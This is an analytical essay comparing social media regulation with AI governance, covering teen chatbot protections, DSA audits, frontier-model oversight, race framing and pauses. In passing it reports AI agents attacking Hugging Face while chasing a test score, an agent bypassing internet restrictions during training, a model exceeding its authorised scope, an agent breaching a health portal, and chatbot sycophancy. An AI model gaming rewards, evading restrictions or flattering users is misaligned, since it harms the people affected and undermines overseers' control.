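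Teenagers could also evade a limit on a general chatbot more easily than one on Instagram, for example by asking a rival chatbot for homework help. Someone attached to a particular companion is less likely to switch, so a limit would be most effective on the apps where dependence is the main concern. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and ended open-ended conversations for users under 18, after a transition period with a two-hour daily limit.

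A strict night-time block could do more harm than the conversation it prevents if it cuts off someone in crisis. A better rule would stop role-play at midnight but still let users reach a crisis line or another person. Alerts to parents are harder to judge. They might bring help in time, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that sends no alerts.

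Hiding like counts addresses comparison with other people, which a private chatbot barely involves. The approval that might keep a user coming back comes from the chatbot itself, so the useful equivalent is a test for sycophancy. Such a test would also help with a weakness that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, identified in the settlement's time limits. He told the Associated Press that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be harmful. Even ten minutes with a chatbot could do serious damage if it encouraged a suicidal user.

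The ban on misleading statements about safety would apply to chatbots almost unchanged, since it concerns what a company tells the public. The requirement that Meta answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours would work poorly, because a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it and nobody else sees it. Age checks suit both social media and chatbots, but they need targets. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* quotes a critic's complaint that the settlement set "no goals, no metrics" for detecting children under 13.

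### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. When the user is a minor, operators must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

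California's extra duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that doesn't check ages may avoid them. The three-hour interval between reminders is much longer than the 15 minutes in Meta's settlement, and many harmful conversations would end before the first reminder. Neither law requires a developer to measure sycophancy or prove that its reminders work.

Existing law can also apply to companion apps. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective age checks. In Congress, bills on children's chatbot use and AI toys have advanced with support from both parties, according to Education Week, but they are still far from becoming law.

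Protection for teenagers has arrived sooner with AI than it did with social media. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced teen accounts in 2024. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, less than four years after launching ChatGPT. In these accounts, the chatbot is not allowed to have romantic conversations or suggest that it has feelings for the user. OpenAI had already added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so even this shorter delay exposed a very large number of people to the earlier version.

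### Safer chatbots and catastrophic risk

A government could solve all these problems and still barely reduce catastrophic risk. A chatbot that never flatters its users, carries no advertisements and checks every user's age could still run on a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software. The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not depend on exploiting lonely users or selling advertisements.

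The technical problems overlap slightly. Sycophancy arises when training rewards a measure of quality, such as user approval, and the model learns to satisfy the measure instead of giving good advice. The Hugging Face agents likewise pursued a test score in ways OpenAI had not intended. Research on how to reward what developers actually want could help with both problems, but a low sycophancy score would not show that an agent can be trusted with internet access.

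Jonathan Haidt told the Associated Press that he considers AI a much bigger threat to children than social media, and that there is no hope of dealing with AI if efforts on social media fail. Success on social media could at least leave regulators with inspectors, legal precedents and some experience of making technology companies comply. Those inspectors would know how to check whether a chatbot recognises that a user is 14, but they would still need virologists and security experts to judge what a frontier model can do.

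## Self-regulation, audits and researchers' access to data

Rules for chatbots and frontier models depend on someone being able to check what AI companies say about these systems. For most of social media's history, social media companies chose who could check them and could withdraw permission at any time. The EU's Digital Services Act has since made many of these checks compulsory for the largest platforms.

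### How platforms cut off researchers

Luca Belli, who co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that platforms began sharing internal data with outside researchers in the late 2010s, when they realised their products might be harming society. No American law protected this access, so companies could end it whenever they chose.

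In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how advertisers targeted political messages. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as its settlement with the FTC required, but an FTC official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for research in the public interest. In 2023, Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Most news organisations could not use its replacement.

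Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy, since Cambridge Analytica got its data through an app built by an academic. But if a company alone decides when privacy outweighs research, it can also use privacy as an excuse to stop research it dislikes.

### Safety staff and the Oversight Board

Companies can weaken their internal checks just as easily. Elon Musk dissolved Twitter's safety advisory council two months after he bought the company in 2022. Australia's eSafety Commissioner later reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 percent and its safety engineers by about 80 percent. OpenAI has done something similar. In 2023, it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later, after both team leaders had left.

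Meta created the most ambitious voluntary check, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has promised to follow those decisions. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, and it does not control how Meta ranks posts. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful posts. The board later complained that Meta had acted hastily and departed from its usual procedure.

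Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, credit Meta as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in defending it. They criticise OpenAI's mental health council, whose advice is not binding and whose members all live in North America, apart from one Briton. A board that rules on single posts would also suit AI poorly, because correcting one chatbot answer would not change the model's training.

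### Where voluntary cooperation worked

Platforms cooperated successfully against terrorist and child-abuse material. A company that finds an image of this kind computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and adds it to a shared database. Other companies compare new uploads with the database and can block the image without exchanging copies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs one such database, although Vykhrest points out that companies set it up only after years of Islamic State propaganda. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children plays a similar role for child-abuse material. American law requires companies to report the child-abuse material they find, so the center's work is not purely voluntary.

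These databases had unusual advantages. Nearly everyone agreed on what the companies should block, sharing a hash revealed no business secrets, and no company gained customers by staying out. AI developers share a similar interest in stopping people who want to build biological weapons. An attacker could split a plan across five chatbots, and only companies that pooled their records would see the whole plan. But a hash matches only known material, so it would not catch a newly worded request.

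Companies may also join a sharing scheme and contribute nothing. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes an American programme for sharing information about cyber threats, which many businesses joined but few gave anything useful. It recommends the aviation industry's approach, where companies send incident reports to a neutral research organisation that circulates them anonymously. This could suit AI developers, who fear that admitting an incident will help a competitor or invite a lawsuit. But anonymity would be harder to maintain when only a few companies could have had the incident.

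### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to carry out risk assessments, pay for an independent audit every year, and give researchers two kinds of data. Since 2023, qualified researchers have been entitled to data that is already public on the service. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

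The act tries to keep auditors independent. They cannot have sold other services to the platform in the previous 12 months, work for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the audit's result. But a platform chooses its auditor and can replace them, so the auditor's future fees may still depend on the result.

### What the first audits found

The first 19 audits appeared in late 2024. The auditors found that companies complied with more than 85 percent of the requirements on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. Yet every report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026), a magazine published by the accounting firm KPMG. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency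 disclosures of nearly all the platforms.

However, most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the 19 audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that on the duties to assess and reduce risk, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and rarely judged whether it worked. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, they gave no opinion on these duties because the European Commission was already investigating those platforms.

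Only X received negative opinions on its handling of these risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected them. X refused to make the changes FTI recommended and hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. Yet FTI had found that X was giving researchers proper access to public data, even though the Commission had already accused the company of failing to do so.

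KPMG (2026) calculated that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent in the second year, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. Platforms may have improved, but the percentages apparently exclude cases where the auditor gave no opinion, since negative, positive and "positive with comments" conclusions add up to 100 percent. X replaced a critical auditor with one that withheld its opinion, which could have lowered the share of negative conclusions without any change at X.

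Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, argue that the auditors' methods were designed for systems such as financial ledgers, which change little between inspections. They propose creating simulated users, recording what the algorithm shows them and checking the results against the law. They cite research showing why an auditor should not rely on a platform's explanations. In that research, TikTok told accounts that had never posted a comment that it had chosen 34 percent of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos".

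A Commission official took a more favourable view, telling MLex that the auditors had worked diligently, that the first round was largely a success and that many companies were correcting their own problems. This may well be true of simple duties, such as publishing a complete report, but the public learns much less from the audits about whether a feed harms children.

### What the first fines achieved

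The Commission's own investigations have been slow. By early December 2026, it had made 20 preliminary findings that platforms had broken the act but had fined only three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. The Commission says its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than punishment for its own sake. In the same week, it ended one case against Meta after the company promised simpler tools for reporting illegal posts and more ways to challenge moderation decisions, as Euronews reported in *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

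The European Commission's case against X addressed the fees for data access that X introduced in 2023. X had offered researchers no more access than anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, and this was one of three grounds for the fine in December 2025. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The law therefore allowed the Commission to act against a barrier that researchers had been unable to remove themselves, but the approval came more than three years after X created it.

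Temu's fine is a better precedent for AI because it concerned the quality of a risk assessment. The online marketplace had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, sees the fine as evidence that paperwork alone no longer satisfies the Commission. Even a good risk assessment is not enough if a company's safeguards are weak. In November, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

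Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission used evidence from civil society groups as well as the company's internal documents in its case against X. A legal right to data therefore helps enforcement as well as research. The Commission did not publish its decision, partly because it thought publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it instead.

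### Who checks frontier developers

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and system cards, which describe the tests of a particular model. Some also invite outside evaluators. Governments have begun to make parts of this compulsory:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
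| Safety framework | The developer | The developer decides | The developer applies its own rule, or changes it |
| System card | The developer | The public, with omissions | No automatic penalty |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator, within limits agreed with the developer | The developer, then often the public after redactions | The developer decides |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public gets summaries; the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation of reporting duties or the developer's own framework |
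| EU code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Possible fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
| Illinois's audit law | An auditor the developer hires | No audits yet | No cases yet |
| White House accord | The company, with an external auditor | The accord provides for a board committee | No legal penalty |

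Belli objects that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still depend mainly on the company's own assessment. Under SB 53, a developer can write a weak framework and comply with it perfectly. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate Reuters reported in August 2026. The EU's code is somewhat stronger. Signing it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the act's requirements.

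SB 53 might also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and supervise organisations that verify AI risks. Illinois should learn from X's change of auditor. A law could require developers to explain why they changed auditors, or it could let a public body assign the auditor. California's supervision might help if the state examines the quality of the audits as well as the auditors' qualifications.

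The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An official without legal powers can embarrass a company, but that may not be enough, since social media platforms cut off researchers despite the embarrassment.

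Audits can't repair a badly designed product, and Vykhrest's lessons from trust and safety work mostly concern what companies should do before an audit. She wants them to include experts from outside technology in their teams, design for safety from the start, disclose problems, prepare for unintended harm and involve the people a product might hurt. Parents and teenagers could tell the maker of a companion chatbot much that engineers would miss. Involving the public is less useful for finding out whether a model can help design a virus, although the public still has an interest in how much risk a company may take.

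### Private conversations and dangerous disclosures

Researchers can study a social media feed from outside by recording what the algorithm shows, at least for public accounts. Chatbot conversations are private, so an outside audit may need users to donate their records, which Belli calls difficult and time-consuming. Researchers can also question a chatbot through simulated accounts, but these cannot show how a real person changes after confiding in a chatbot for a year.

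Donated records are especially poor for studying rare harms. By OpenAI's figure, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If donors resembled other users, 1,000 of them would include only one or two such people, and finding 150 would take about 100,000. People in distress may also be less willing to share their conversations. Only OpenAI has enough records to study these harms properly.

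The EU's rule on public data does not cover these conversations. Researchers will have to request access through national regulators, and it is not yet clear whether that route covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Any access must also protect confessions that users never meant to share. A company could let approved researchers run their analyses on its own computers and take away only totals. A regulator could decide on requests the company refuses.

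Disclosure creates a different danger with frontier models. A detailed report might tell an attacker which steps of a biological project a model can help with, or how testers got around its safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test. SB 53 allows redactions to protect public safety and trade secrets. But redactions can also hide weak evidence, and METR's study of AI research at Anthropic lost most of its most informative evidence to them. A government testing body could read the full report while the public gets a summary, as long as the body can say publicly when the summary is misleading.

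### Do promises survive competition?

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

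A promise to pause only when far ahead can bind at most one company at a time, and it binds none when the leaders are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in early September 2026. Anthropic made its competitive position a condition of the new policy, which is strong evidence that competition weakens promises.

Yet both companies did pause later that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during training. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*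 (2026), the Press Trust of India quoted the company's promise to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses count against the claim that a company will never stop while its rivals continue, but they were short. If capabilities double every four months, a company that makes no progress for two weeks ends up with about 8 percent less capability than it would otherwise have had. A company that stops for a year misses three doublings and ends up with an eighth of the capability. A company can stop for two weeks while its rivals continue, but it might not survive stopping for a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, about two months after its wider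 pause.

The companies were also responding to failures that had already happened, some of which threatened their own security. OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry. A pause after an accident is valuable, but Anthropic's old promise was meant to apply before an accident happened. And the companies decided for themselves what to pause and when it was safe to restart.

Public promises still have some legal force, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about what it does. But this may encourage companies to promise less, or to withdraw a promise openly before breaking it.

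### The case for a dedicated regulator

Napoli and Adi count the lack of a dedicated regulator among the main failures of social media governance. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain the consequences by comparison with "technical debt" in software, which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline and which makes every later change harder. They argue that governments build up a similar "regulatory debt" when they handle new technologies with laws written for other purposes.

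Their main example is privacy. In 1973, a government committee proposed that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies in 1974 but not to companies. Later laws covered particular industries or responded to particular scandals. Congress passed one in 1988 to protect video rental records, because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. What a person tells a chatbot about an illness may therefore have less legal protection than their video rental records.

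Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of proposals for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. A similar body for AI would have no laws to enforce and no agency to oversee it.

Their argument is convincing for consumer products, where the same company may control the chatbot, the phone and the advertising data. It is less convincing as a reason to delay rules for frontier AI until Congress has fixed everything else. They accept that narrower laws may be necessary now, and Congress has failed for years to agree on privacy alone. A dedicated regulator can also be slow. The Commission had specialist staff when it opened its case against X in December 2023, but still took two years to issue a fine. At recent rates, AI time horizons would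 double about six times in two years.

An AI regulator would therefore need powers it could use during an investigation, such as ordering a test or pausing a release. It could also choose the auditors. The largest platforms already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Frontier developers could fund their audits through a similar fee, without being able to replace an auditor for being too critical.

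## National security and the idea of a race

If a regulator could pause an AI release, opponents would object that a pause at home gives China time to catch up. Social media regulators seldom had to answer this objection. It is an example of race framing, which presents a technology mainly as a contest between states that one side must win.

Social media policy grew out of concerns other than national security. Arguments over Section 230 were mostly about free speech, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal was about privacy. The FTC sued Meta over competition, and the states' later cases were about children. National security came up mainly because of Russian propaganda, TikTok, and Facebook's warnings about Chinese rivals.

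### Foreign threats on social media

During the 2016 presidential campaign, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook told Congress that up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's posts over two years, though many may have scrolled past them. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the agency's posts on Twitter, and that exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements, but Congress never passed it. In this case, national security was an argument for regulation, because the threat came through American platforms.

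Mark Zuckerberg used national security as an argument against regulation. At a Senate hearing in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a speech the following year, he said that six of the ten largest internet platforms were Chinese, whereas almost all had been American a decade earlier. The FTC sued his company anyway in 2020.

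With TikTok, the Chinese rival already had a product in wide use in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a bill against the app by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024, eight days after the bill was introduced. President Biden signed a revised version in April. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and hosting companies. On 17 January, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Court relied on Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users, not on the fear that it could manipulate what they saw.

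TikTok went offline for several hours, then returned when Trump promised not to enforce the deadline. He postponed enforcement repeatedly until investors completed a deal in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new American company, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 percent each. Congress had acted unusually fast, but the sale took 21 months and depended on the president's negotiations with China. The law also did nothing about endless feeds or teenagers' sleep, because it regulated only who owned the platform.

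### Race framing in American AI policy

Race framing became central to federal policy on frontier AI within a few years. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan recommended removing rules that slowed AI companies, but it also recommended that the government test frontier models for security risks and explore ways to track exported chips.

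On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He had warned that restrictive policies would leave AI "destroyed in its infancy", according to Business Day. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, although the newspaper describes this one as forbidding states to regulate. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a federal law to replace them. The order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, so a state could still protect children from chatbots. Framing AI as a race therefore threatened rules on frontier models more than rules on consumer products.

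Trump kept to this position for most of 2026. In September, he rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". He also claimed that China had no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). This is wrong, because China has regulated public chatbots since 2023 and introduced rules on humanlike AI services in July 2026. However, those rules also serve censorship, and they don't show that China controls the dangers of its frontier models.

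### How officials stopped two models in June 2026

The same administration also intervened on national security grounds, more forcefully than most proposed safety laws would allow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

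Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Fable was built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep users from Mythos's strongest cybersecurity skills. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around those safeguards. The company replied that the method worked only in a narrow case, exposed minor flaws already known, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. According to RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and White House concern about China's access to Mythos. The government did not publish its evidence.

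Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to say it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

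Critics disagreed about the motive for the order. Some saw it as punishment, because Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Ball thought extreme concern for national security could also explain it, but he found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while cutting the British off from American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued, in a post on X quoted by Kahn, that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was.

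The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue secret orders to single companies. Officials who block safety laws to win a race may therefore end up with cruder controls when a model frightens them. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set by statute.

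### Two ways to model a race

Whether the idea of a race is a good reason to reject safety rules depends on what each country would do if the other held back. Game theorists call one possibility a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the first number in each pair ranks the outcome for the United States and the second ranks it for China, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China restrains | China races |
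|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

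An assurance game differs in one respect. Each country still dislikes being the only one to hold back, but it values mutual restraint more than a lead:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now the best response to restraint, but racing is still the best response to racing, so what a country does depends on how much it trusts the other. If we treat the payoffs as quantities and *p* is the probability that China restrains, the United States expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind were disastrous, with a payoff of −4 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above six sevenths, or about 86 percent. Two countries could therefore race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

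Which game the two countries are playing depends partly on how dangerous the technology is to whoever leads. Suppose a lead is worth 10 if the leader keeps control of its AI and 0 if it does not, and mutual restraint is worth 6. A lead is then worth less than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is above 40 percent. People who disagree about that chance may therefore disagree about which game applies.

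A race alone doesn't show which game governments are in, because mutual racing is stable in both. Promises to slow down don't show it either, since a government that intends to cheat would also make them to get its rival to slow down. Better evidence would be whether a government keeps racing when it has good reason to believe its rival has stopped, or whether it accepts inspections that would expose its own cheating. Records of private discussions would also help, especially if they showed how much leaders would give up for a lead.

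The history of biological weapons is a warning about treaties without inspections. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, as the first table predicts, and because the treaty had no inspections, its rivals had no reliable way to find out.

The same logic applies to companies. The blog Continuations argues that no AI developer can slow down alone without losing its position, but that all would gain if everyone slowed, because customers need years to absorb what current models can do. This could describe either game. If a company would gain most by racing while the others slowed, it would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement, not just reassurance.

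### Is there really a race?

In a paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead the AI race because leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that democracies should not give away their substantial advantage in compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. On this view, a lead makes safety easier because it gives the leader time to be careful.

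The United States can pass safety laws even if it is in a real race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. A 2 percent loss would turn a tenfold lead into a 9.8-fold one. These are a blogger's rough estimates, and they would not apply to a year-long pause. But anyone who opposes incident reporting or outside tests because of China needs to show that they would shrink the American lead by much more than this.

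Others think that talk of a race helps to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even before any race exists, because it makes rivals insecure and discourages open discussion of safety. A real race, they argued, would encourage developers to cut corners and could concentrate power in the winner's hands. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China's leaders were racing to build superintelligence, as many Americans claimed.

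Countries have raced against imaginary leads before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, but by then the Americans were already building hundreds.

China's response to Amodei's call for a slower pace fits the Cambridge argument. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that nobody should expect China to negotiate after being called a grave danger. But Chinese officials may have rejected the proposal because it would keep China behind, regardless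 of how Amodei worded it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what leading means. A small advantage in models might matter less than factories, energy or alliances, and a country that built an overwhelmingly powerful AI might not control it. China's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a short race decided by the best model. Its government delayed large imports of Nvidia chips, apparently because it valued its own chip industry more. The two countries do compete over chips and models, but neither government has shown that one side will soon win permanently.

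### Acting alone and acting together

A country can protect its own social media users without an agreement with other countries. When Australia banned accounts for under-16s, it did not need the United States or China to do the same. India blocked TikTok in 2020 while other countries kept it. When such rules fail, the reason is usually weak enforcement at home.

Governments can restrict consumer chatbots much as they have restricted TikTok. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek also released its models' weights, so an Italian company could run the same model without sending any data to China. Blocking the app addresses the privacy problem but does little about dangerous capabilities in the model.

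A frontier model can harm people in countries that never allowed it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia could order Instagram to check users' ages. It could also pass a law to punish OpenAI after a breach, but its regulators do not supervise how the company trains and tests its agents in California. A virus made with a model's help would cross borders even more easily.

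National rules can still reduce the worldwide risk, because so few countries have frontier developers. Suppose American developers account for 80 percent of that risk and Chinese developers for 20 percent (these numbers are invented). An American law that halved the American risk would reduce the total by 40 percent. If Chinese developers then rushed to take the lead and doubled their risk, the total would still be 20 percent lower than before the law. The Chinese risk would have to triple to cancel the law's benefit.

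AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, arguing that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. It suggests starting with American rules and later expanding them into an international agreement. That order makes sense for testing and reporting, which have little downside even if China refuses to take part. A long halt would be much riskier without an agreement and a way to check compliance.

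### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The Hugging Face attack had become public less than two weeks earlier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued on 12 September that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and eventually cooperating with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Companies in an assurance game would behave this way, but admitting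 evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace could protect its lead, which is a reason for someone else to set the pace but doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

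On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Most of the earlier pauses followed failures. If capabilities double every four months, six weeks without progress would leave a model about a fifth less capable than it would have been. The real loss is probably less, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects.

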